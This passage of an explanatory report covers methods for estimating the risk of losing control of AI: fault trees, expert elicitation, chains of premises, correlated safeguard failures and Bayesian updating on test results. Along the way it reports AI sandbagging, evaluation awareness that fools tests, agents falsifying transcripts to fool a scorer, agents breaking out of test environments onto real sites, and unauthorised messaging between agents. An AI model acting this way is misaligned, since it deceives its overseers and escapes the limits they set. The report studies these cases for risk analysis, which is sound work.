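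Test scores may also understate what an AI can do, because the AI might deliberately perform badly, known as sandbagging, or the testers might fail to bring out all its abilities. Murray and colleagues warn that either would be a common cause of error, making the estimates too low across all the models at once. Sandbagging is especially troubling for loss of control, because a system that hides its abilities from its developers may be the one the analyst is worried about.

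Extreme outcomes are also difficult to estimate, and a takeover model is entirely about one. The experts in the cyber study gave ranges around average damage. Murray and colleagues say this approach probably underestimates total damage when rare disasters account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling such disasters separately.

### Finding the questions that matter

Experts have little evidence to go on, so it helps to know which questions are worth their time. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) looked for events in the coming decades that would change people's estimates of the risk from AI. The institute had already run a large forecasting tournament on threats to humanity.

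Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000 with AI as a direct cause. The interviewees then named earlier events that would change their estimates, and the researchers turned these suggestions into 75 precise questions.

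McCaslin and colleagues scored questions by their value of information, which here means how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. For an earlier event C and the final outcome U:

- VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))
- D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D measures how far a new probability q is from the old probability p. The researchers divide the result by the highest possible score, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is P(U). A question scores 0 percent if its answer would change nothing and 100 percent if it would settle whether U happens.

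One superforecaster's answers show how an unlikely event can score highly. This person put the risk of extinction at 0.1 percent and gave a 0.5 percent chance that AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their money, voting, travel or other basic parts of life by 2030. If that happened, the person's estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10 percent. The question scores 25 percent because futures where the event happens account for half of the person's total extinction risk (0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005, out of 0.001).

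Two groups rated the questions that passed an initial screening. The eight sceptical superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25 percent on average, and the eleven concerned experts put it at about 17 percent. Some of their average scores were:

| Event | Sceptical superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting or travel by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
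| Specialists judge by 2030 that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response is ineffective | 6.3% | Not asked |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system by 2050 because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, investment in AI is high but the signs for safety are poor | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no artificial general intelligence meets the tests for being aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

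The sceptics learned most from visible harm, while the experts learned most from whether AI was becoming safe as it became more capable. One explanation is that the experts already expected powerful AI and mainly wanted to know whether anyone could align it. The sceptics doubted that the danger was real, so they wanted to see evidence of harm first.

These averages are fragile because only four to six experts answered each question. Without the superforecaster whose score was 25 percent, the sceptics' average for the same question would fall from 3.6 to about 0.5 percent, below their score for the pathogen question. The sceptics' ratings showed no statistically significant differences between questions. When seven of the superforecasters returned to the subject in 2024, two had raised their estimates of extinction about fourfold. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether recent events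 or the exercise itself had changed their minds.

Still, the interviews produced questions about events up to 2030 that were, by the superforecasters' ratings, on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. An analyst could use the same interviews to find events for a fault tree, then focus the elicitation on those with the highest scores.

### Signs of poor elicitation

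A set of round numbers can be an early sign that an expert has not thought carefully about the estimates. An expert who answers "50 percent" may mean an even chance or may simply have no idea. Rounding errors also compound when an analyst multiplies probabilities. If an expert believes that each of six conditions has an 85 percent chance but rounds each to 90, the product rises from 38 to 53 percent. At the low end, 1 percent and 0.1 percent may both feel like "very unlikely", but the choice between them changes the result tenfold. Asking for a range and a reason helps to show whether the expert has thought about the number.

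An expert's answers may also contradict each other. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent can't consistently assign a 20 percent chance to an event that would raise the risk to 10 percent, because that event alone would contribute 2 percent. McCaslin and colleagues checked for this in their survey and asked people to revise their answers. Experts should also be asked about estimates that stay the same however capable the AI becomes, as one expert's did in the cyber study.

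Vaguely defined events are harder to spot because the estimates can look reasonable. When McCaslin and colleagues asked about a future without aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070, the experts' estimates of the probability of extinction rose by about half, while the superforecasters' fell by about a fifth. The superforecasters may have taken the absence of an aligned system to mean that nobody had built such an intelligence at all, in which case the two groups would have been forecasting different futures. Asking first whether anyone builds such a system, and then whether it is aligned if they do, would remove this ambiguity. Questions that join several events with "or" cause a similar problem. One of the 75 questions would count as true if charitable giving collapsed in the United States, if corruption rose sharply there or in Europe, or if autocracy spread worldwide, so readers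 cannot tell from a single answer which of these the expert had in mind.

Probability estimates can depend heavily on which experts are chosen. McCaslin and colleagues found their interviewees through funders and personal contacts. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the risk of extinction above 10 percent and only one put it below 1 percent, whereas the median expert estimate in the institute's earlier tournament was 3 percent. In the rating survey, all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were experts on the subject, so it is impossible to tell whether the two groups differed because of their views on AI, their training or their skill at forecasting.

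An average of expert estimates depends on how many experts from each camp take part. If ten experts say 20 percent and two say 1 percent, the average is about 17 percent. If two say 20 percent and ten say 1 percent, it is about 4 percent, although each camp's view is the same. Inviting more people from the larger camp would make the average look more precise without making it more accurate. Where experts fall into camps, the analyst should report an estimate for each camp and say how the organisers found the experts.

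## Combining the branches into one estimate

Once every event has a probability, the analyst can work up through the gates to a single probability for the top event. The arithmetic is simple, but two people with similar beliefs can reach very different estimates, depending on how they divide the problem and which causes they think the branches share.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is a chain of six premises, which works like six events under one AND gate. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

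| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power against people's intentions are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
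| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 5 lower the total most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release, unless a system deceived its testers. He thought such deception was possible but required a particular set of incentives. On premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which falls far short of ending human power. It would also give people a strong reason to act.

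He called the result "highly-unstable". It ranged from about 1 to 40 percent when he used low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

As in ASI-PATH, each probability has to be conditional on the earlier premises being true. If the damage in premise 4 requires the first three premises to be true, its overall probability is 14 percent. An expert who entered that figure instead of 65 percent would count the earlier doubts twice, and the final product would fall from 5.1 to 1.1 percent.

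Carlsmith's appendix shows how a premise's probability depends on what is already assumed. It shortens the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. The second is premise 3 of the long version, but it gets 35 percent instead of 40 because the short version does not assume strong incentives. The short version requires less, so its total should be at least as high as the long version's, but it is slightly lower, at 4.6 percent. Carlsmith rounds both totals to 5 percent and treats differences of this size as noise. Still, even a careful author working alone found it hard to keep two versions of one argument consistent.

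### Do long chains push the estimate down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for a way of making almost anything look unlikely. Someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies. The product falls quickly as the stages increase:

| Probability of each step | Three steps | Six steps | Twelve steps |
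|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

Over six steps, the choice between 70 and 90 percent changes the result more than fourfold.

Carlsmith acknowledged three ways his chain of premises might mislead. People may find it hard to imagine having already learned that the earlier premises are true. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the total. And the catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false.

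The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thought these problems had distorted Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

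His main reason is that the steps may share an underlying cause. If the first few steps of a forecast come true, whoever named them probably understood something, so the later steps become much more likely. For example, suppose a theory about AI has an even chance of being right. If it is right, each of six steps has a 90 percent chance of happening, and if it is wrong, each has a 10 percent chance. Before any step happens, each has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the six figures gives 1.6 percent. But once the first step has happened, the theory is probably right, which makes the other steps more likely. The correct probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened, are 50, 82, 89, 90, 90 and 90 percent, and their product is 27 percent.

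Soares's own estimates suggest that this adjustment is hard to make. He arrived at a 77 percent chance of catastrophe using the three-premise version and 69 percent using all six premises. He considered both figures too low and suspected that he had not fully corrected for the fallacy.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do need many things to happen. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you deserves a very low probability. He thinks an argument should be divided where its uncertainties are separate, and that a factor driving several steps should become its own premise. He also doubted that the steps in his argument were so closely connected, since how hard it is to make AI safe has little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives. A short argument can also hide requirements that a longer one would expose.

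Multiplying the factors gives an exact result when each one is properly conditional on the earlier steps. The objection is about whether people can supply such factors, and Soares gives persuasive reasons to doubt that they can. An analyst can test for the problem by asking experts to imagine that the first three steps have happened, explain how, and only then estimate the probability of the fourth.

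The two men also disagree about the world, including on premises 3 and 5. Replacing just those two of Carlsmith's values with Soares's would raise the total from 5 to 27 percent. On premise 5, Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so people might never get a warning on that scale. He also expects them to waste any warning they do get. He calls the coronavirus pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risks and predicts that governments will still not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong public reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents. He was also considering a higher figure for premise 5, because people might often lose power altogether in worlds with a trillion dollars of damage.

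### Which side gets the AND gate

Carlsmith also restated his argument in terms of survival, partly to offset the tendency to give any alarming claim a low probability. Soares objected that this left the structure unchanged, because survival still needed only one premise to be false. With six premises at 50 percent each, the method gives survival a probability of 63 in 64.

He proposed writing the case for survival as a chain too. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is only 22.5 percent. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if some of these conditions were missing. If it had an even chance whenever at least one was missing, its chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or 61 percent. Neither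 chain is neutral, so an analyst should write out both and investigate if the two totals don't add up to roughly 100 percent.

A long list of separate routes to catastrophe causes the opposite error. Twenty routes at 5 percent each add up to 100 percent, or to 64 percent with the OR formula. But if every route requires someone to build a superintelligent system, and the chance of that is 40 percent, the total can't exceed 40 percent. If the routes are independent once such a system exists, the total is 37 percent.

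Splitting an event into more branches can also raise the total estimate, even without new evidence. An analyst who first gives "the AI escapes" a 5 percent chance might later split it into ten ways of escaping. Giving any of them less than 2 percent may feel dismissive, but ten independent routes at 2 percent each give an 18 percent chance of escape. Unless the exercise has revealed a good reason to change the original 5 percent, the analyst should reduce the ten figures until they agree with it.

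### Safeguards that fail together

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. This omission matters most where several safeguards protect against the same danger.

If two safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 1 percent of the time. Now suppose half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, such as an AI that can recognise when people are testing it. This cause has a probability of 5 percent and defeats both safeguards. Each safeguard must then fail for its own reasons in 5.3 percent of the remaining cases to keep its total at 10 percent.

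```
Both safeguards fail: 5.3%  (OR)
├── Shared cause defeats both: 5%
└── Both fail for separate reasons: 0.3%  (AND)
    ├── Safeguard A fails for its own reasons: 5.3%
    └── Safeguard B fails for its own reasons: 5.3%
```

The exact probability that both safeguards fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526², or about 5.3 percent. Testing each safeguard on its own would still show a 10 percent failure rate, so it would not reveal that the pair fails about five times as often as the 1 percent expected if their failures were independent.

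The shared cause also changes which improvement is worth making. A third safeguard with the same weakness would lower the risk only from 5.3 to 5.0 percent, whereas a calculation that assumed independent failures would give a fall from 1 to 0.1 percent. Halving the probability of the shared cause would lower the risk to 2.8 percent, compared with 5.1 percent from halving the probability that each original safeguard fails separately.

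Under an OR gate, a shared cause lowers the total probability. If either of two events is enough for a catastrophe and each has a 10 percent chance, the total is 19 percent when they are independent. If the same 5 percent shared cause can trigger both, the total is 14.7 percent, because the two events happen together more often. An analyst who assumes independence throughout a large tree therefore makes errors in both directions and has no reason to expect them to cancel.

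An analyst who can name the shared cause can draw it as its own event. Touzet and colleagues also describe methods for less obvious connections. One is a Bayesian network, but the choice of its arrows is a strong assumption that can be hard to check. Another is a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. It lets the analyst vary how strongly the failures are correlated while keeping each safeguard's failure rate fixed. Choosing the right copula is difficult, particularly without data on joint failures. The two failure rates of 10 percent alone allow any probability of joint failure from 0 to 10 percent.

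Failures may also depend on what happened earlier. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing detector. Attackers learn from their first hundred failed attempts, so the next attempt is more dangerous than the average of the past ones. A model that treated attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed would underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. The same would apply to an AI system that could learn from its failed attempts to get around a safeguard.

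### Averaging people who disagree

When experts give different probabilities for the same tree, the order of the calculation matters. With the figures that Baum and colleagues derived for Bostrom and Goertzel, an analyst can average each factor and then multiply, or multiply each man's factors and then average the results:

- Factors first: 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.725 = 0.26
- Whole models first: (0.513 + 0.100) ÷ 2 = 0.31

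Averaging the factors treats each disagreement as a separate question, so Bostrom could be right about containment while Goertzel is right about the AI's goals. With three disagreements there are eight combinations, and 0.26 is the average of their products. Averaging the whole models allows only two of these combinations, the one where Bostrom is right about everything and the one where Goertzel is.

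Whether to average the factors or the totals should depend on whether the disagreements share a cause. Baum and colleagues sided with Goertzel on two points and with Bostrom on the third, so for them the questions were largely separate. Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates, by contrast, differ in the same direction on all six premises. Averaging their factors gives 23 percent, while averaging their totals gives 37 percent. If a single difference in outlook explains all six gaps, 37 percent is the better figure, because learning that Soares was right about one premise should make his other estimates more credible. Either way, the analyst should also report the two individual totals, 5 and 69 percent.

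### Carrying an "other" branch

No fault tree includes every route to losing control. Carlsmith describes his total as a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because one could happen even if some of his six premises were false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases, though he calls this adjustment especially unprincipled. He leaves out catastrophes that do not involve power-seeking by AI, such as those in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

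The simplest way to include missing routes is to add an "other" event under an OR gate at the top of the tree. If the named routes have a 5 percent chance and the others a 2 percent chance, the total is 6.9 percent, assuming independence. ASI-PATH has several "other" events further down, such as other kinds of seed AI, but these lead to catastrophe only if all six main conditions hold, so they cannot represent a route that bypasses one of those conditions.

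Experts have little basis for estimating the size of the "other" branch, so it is best to show the total with and without it. A record of past revisions may help them estimate it. If each new group of reviewers finds important routes missing from the tree, the branch should stay large. If it contributes more than the named routes, the detailed tree explains only a minor part of the estimate.

The tree could also be wrong in ways that make the risk too high. Carlsmith felt that his whole scenario was "a very specific way things could go", and that detailed visions of this type usually turn out wrong. He also noted that the people he discusses the subject with are mostly people who already worry about it. To allow for such errors, an analyst can give the model itself a probability of being right:

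P = w × P(catastrophe if the model is right) + (1 − w) × P(catastrophe if it is wrong)

Suppose an analyst is 70 percent confident in the model that Baum and colleagues used to estimate a risk of 25 percent, so w is 0.7. If the analyst knows nothing about the risk when the model is wrong, the total risk could be anywhere from 17.5 to 47.5 percent. Greater confidence in the model narrows this range, but refining the probabilities within the model does not.

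### What simulation adds

The preprint with the bow-tie diagram used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws inputs at random from ranges of values. Touzet and colleagues recommend the method for AI because it shows how uncertain inputs combine, but they warn that the output is only as reliable as the ranges.

Take six steps that must all happen, each with a probability that is equally likely to be 50, 70 or 90 percent. The results depend on how the computer draws the values:

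| Method | Mean | Median | Middle 90 percent of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value of 70 percent for every step | 11.8% | 11.8% | None |
| A separate draw for each step | 11.8% | 9.9% | 3.9% to 25% |
| All six steps high, middling or low together | 22.2% | 11.8% | 1.6% to 53% |

With separate draws, simulation doesn't change the mean, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. The median is lower because a few high results pull the mean above it. When the six values rise and fall together, the mean almost doubles. This case fits an expert who is unsure about a general question that affects every step, such as how hard it is to control an AI.

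The mean is the right summary for the probability that the catastrophe happens. If the true probability is equally likely to be 1.6, 11.8 or 53 percent, the overall chance is their average, 22 percent. The median is only 11.8 percent, so a report that gives just the median can understate the risk. Drawing every input independently can understate both the risk and the uncertainty. Carlsmith found that random sampling somewhat narrowed his range of 1 to 40 percent, but he noted that it missed some of the correlations.

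### Ignorance and chance

Even a carefully simulated probability mixes two kinds of uncertainty. An expert may say 25 percent because the outcome depends on chance, like drawing a heart from a shuffled deck, or because they have almost no evidence. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that ignorance is the larger problem for catastrophic AI risks ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). For example, a test might show that a model keeps up a deception 85 percent of the time, but experts still wouldn't know when it would start deceiving people outside the test or how society would respond.

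Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes two measures from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. How likely are you to roll a star?

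- Belief is 1/6, because you know of one star.
- Plausibility is 4/6, because all three unknown sides could also have stars.
- A reasonable probability is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is the 3/6 you do not know. If you had seen every side, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be equal.

Lohn writes such an assessment as a triplet [C, N, I], for certainty in catastrophe, certainty in no catastrophe, and ignorance. The three add up to 1, and for the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C ÷ (C + N), which gives 1/3 for the die. This formula assumes that the unknown part resembles the known part. If each unknown side were instead equally likely to be a star or a blank, the probability would be 5/12, so converting a triplet into a probability requires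 a judgement about the unknown part.

Very different triplets can give the same probability. For example, [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both correspond to 25 percent, but an expert with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant, while one with the second knows almost nothing. Their Plausibilities are 0.25 and 0.997, respectively.

Lohn applies this to a study by the Forecasting Research Institute in which a sceptical group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. The estimates differ by a factor of 250, but the groups could in principle have the same Belief:

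| Group | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

In that case the two groups would agree on the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only on the evidence against it and on how much they do not know. The study did not collect triplets, so this is only a mathematical possibility. Lohn thinks the groups probably differed in Belief as well, because the concerned group found it persuasive that more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics stressed that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

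Combining several experts is harder with triplets than with probabilities. Lohn considers two experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.32, and the Plausibility is 1. If both assign the rest to certainty that there will be no catastrophe, they partly contradict each other, with a weight of 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 0.29. Yager's rule counts this contradiction as ignorance, giving the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the remaining weights, giving [0.042, 0.958, 0].

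Both rules assume that the experts bring independent evidence, and the effect of this assumption grows with each expert added. If ten experts are each 20 percent certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 89 percent. If they instead assign the remaining 80 percent to no catastrophe, Dempster's rule puts the chance of catastrophe at about one in a million. Experts on superintelligence have mostly read the same arguments, so neither result would be credible. For people who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which raises each person's values to a fractional power, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The outcome usually lies between the individual assessments, much like an average.

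In a fault tree, if the evidence about each step is independent, the Beliefs under an AND gate multiply, and so do the Plausibilities. Six steps with a Belief of 0.5 and a Plausibility of 0.9 give a total Belief of 0.016 and a total Plausibility of 0.53. A lack of knowledge that seems tolerable at each step therefore leaves the probability of the top event almost undetermined.

A decision-maker can see more clearly what an estimate is based on. If experts say 25 percent because they understand the danger well and the outcome depends on chance, further study will change little, and the decision-maker must choose whether to accept the risk. If they say 25 percent because they have hardly any evidence, it could be worth delaying to run tests. Analysts can make a similar distinction within probability theory by using a range of values instead of one, but Lohn objects that they must then choose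 a probability distribution over that range and can rarely justify their choice.

Belief and Plausibility do not provide a single number to multiply by the size of the harm or to compare between options. A Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997 fall on opposite sides of almost any limit that a regulator might set. A high Plausibility is also easy to obtain, since a person who knows nothing about a claim must give it a Plausibility of 1, whether the claim is that AI will cause a catastrophe or that AI will prevent one. Lohn accepts that experts have had more practice with probabilities and that the different rules can produce strange results. He would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

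## Checking the model against tests and incidents

Analysts can't check their estimate for the top event against past cases, because there are none. But developers can test some of the tree's lower branches, and since the summer of 2026 they have also been able to study real escapes from test environments. Touzet and colleagues want analysts to update risk models as evaluations, incidents and simulated attacks provide new evidence, which means deciding how much each result should change an estimate.

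### Updating on a test result

Suppose an analyst sees a 20 percent chance that a system has a hidden harmful goal. A test detects 60 percent of such goals and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of harmless systems. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 200 would have the goal, and 80 of those would pass the test. Of the 800 harmless ones, 760 would pass. A system that passes therefore has the goal with a probability of 80 in 840, or about 9.5 percent. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

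P(goal given a pass) = P(goal) × P(pass given goal) ÷ P(pass)

Now suppose the system can tell when people are testing it, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and detection falls to 20 percent. Of the 200 systems with the goal, 160 pass, so the probability after a clean result is 160 in 920, or about 17 percent, which hardly changes the analyst's estimate.

Repeating the test helps only if a test that missed a harmful goal once might detect it the next time. If each attempt has an independent 60 percent chance of detecting the goal, a second clean result lowers the probability that the system is harmful to about 4 percent. But the test may always catch 60 percent of harmful systems and never catch the rest, because those systems recognise the test. In that case, the probability is still about 10 percent after a second clean result. After ten clean results it would be 14 percent, because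 four in ten harmless systems would have set off a false alarm by then, whereas the systems that recognise the test never would.

The detection rate is hard to measure. A developer can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether testers find it, but a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Systems also study their tests. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Some of the agents had read the published paper about the test and tried to work out how a scorer would judge them.

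Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, and showed no sign of trying to disguise their written reasoning. A test that relied only on the record of actions would have missed some of what happened.

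In another experiment, in October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to stop. The agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. When researchers switched them to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and went back to the real one, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026). Epoch could not confirm which models were involved.

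A test result can affect more than one branch. In a tree where catastrophe requires both a hidden goal, at 20 percent, and a failure of containment, at 50 percent, the total is 10 percent. A clean result on the better test cuts the total to 4.8 percent if the chance of containment failing stays at 50 percent. That may be too low, because the harmful systems that pass are disproportionately those that deceive people well, and they may also be better at defeating containment. If containment would fail 70 percent of the time against them, the total is 6.7 percent.

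### When nothing happens

Often the only evidence is that an accident has not happened yet. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives p close to 3/n, which statisticians use as an upper 95 percent bound. After 300 trials without an event, the bound is about 1 percent. A higher rate is still possible, but it would have produced at least one event more than 95 percent of the time.

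The bound can look impressively low when each trial is as small as a single decision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026. If none of a billion independent decisions causes a catastrophe, the bound is three in a billion per decision. But if the agents make another billion decisions next month, that rate would produce three catastrophes on average. Similarly, twelve weeks without an event cannot exclude, at the same 95 percent level, a rate that makes an event in the next twelve weeks 95 percent likely. An analyst may have other reasons to think such a rate absurd.

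Bringing the bound below 1 percent a year by waiting would take 300 years without an incident. The record also applies only to the systems that produced it, so a developer that releases a more capable model every few months keeps restarting the count. A system waiting for a better opportunity would behave well until it found one.

The 3/n bound also holds only if observers notice every event. If they would detect only one in ten, it rises to 30/n. At OpenAI, agents in training had begun leaving each other messages without permission by 12 May 2026, and one had gained unintended internet access by 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant. If those people had kept a record of containment failures, it would have shown none for June.

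### How the reactor estimates fared

Nuclear engineers have had half a century to compare their fault trees with events. The *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis told the NRC that fault trees and event trees were sound tools, but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not say whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted.

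American plants had by then run for something over 400 reactor-years, so the published figure implied about a 2 percent chance of a core melt by that date. An analyst who had considered 1 in 2,000 equally plausible should now have favoured it by about eight to one. The longer record is kinder to the study, though the verdict depends on what counts as one event. (The reactor-years below are rounded.)

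| Record to date | Core melts | Number expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, about 5,000 reactor-years | 1 | 0.25 | 22% |
| World, about 20,000 reactor-years, counting accidents | 3 | 1 | 8% |
| World, about 20,000 reactor-years, counting reactors | 5 | 1 | 0.4% |

The last two rows differ because of Fukushima, where a single tsunami in 2011 led to three core meltdowns. Counting them separately treats one common cause as three independent failures. The comparison is also loose because the study examined two American designs, and the Chernobyl reactor was very different from either. Operators also changed their plants and training after Three Mile Island, so the later record comes from safer reactors than the ones in the study.

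The study did better as a qualitative model. It had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk when regulators were concentrating on large pipe ruptures. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. Much the same had happened in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the reactor was at low power and the staff closed off the leak in time. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn other operators, but no warning reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

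The NRC later began analysing such near misses, which it calls precursors. Analysts take a real event, assign a probability of 1 to the failures that occurred, and use the model to calculate how likely the event was to become an accident. In the earlier example of a plant with two pumps, the loss of pump A raises the chance of losing all cooling from 0.11 to 1.1 percent. The method would suit AI incidents if investigators record the right facts. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

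### Is AI research feeding on itself?

The most direct evidence about the self-improvement branch of ASI-PATH comes from AI companies' own research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude either led or worked at the next level down, doing large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did none of the work without human involvement.

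IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the measure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Using Claude as the judge is an obvious weakness. Also, if much of the work was already just below "leads", a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of it into that category. The rise from 1 to 26 percent therefore does not mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much to research, or that research sped up at all.

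*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends tracking several other quantities, including how researchers divide their time and the share of the research budget spent on capital. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, but looking for a doubling is a coarse test that would miss a 50 percent speedup. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic argument for overlooking large accelerations that could occur before research is fully automated.

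Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find better algorithms. Each round may also be harder than the last, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. The acceleration sustains itself only if the following product is greater than 1:

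return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set the return to research at 1, meaning that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 extra points roughly double research effort, or about 15 percent more effort per point.

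There is almost no direct evidence for the effort gained per point, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. They conclude that the loop has probably not been strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

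The margin is less certain than the comparison of 9 with 15 percent implies. The return to research depends on how fast algorithms improve, and the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. They use threefold. Putting other values into their formula gives these loop strengths, where anything above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Staff twice as productive | Staff four times as productive |
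|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Threefold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Tenfold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

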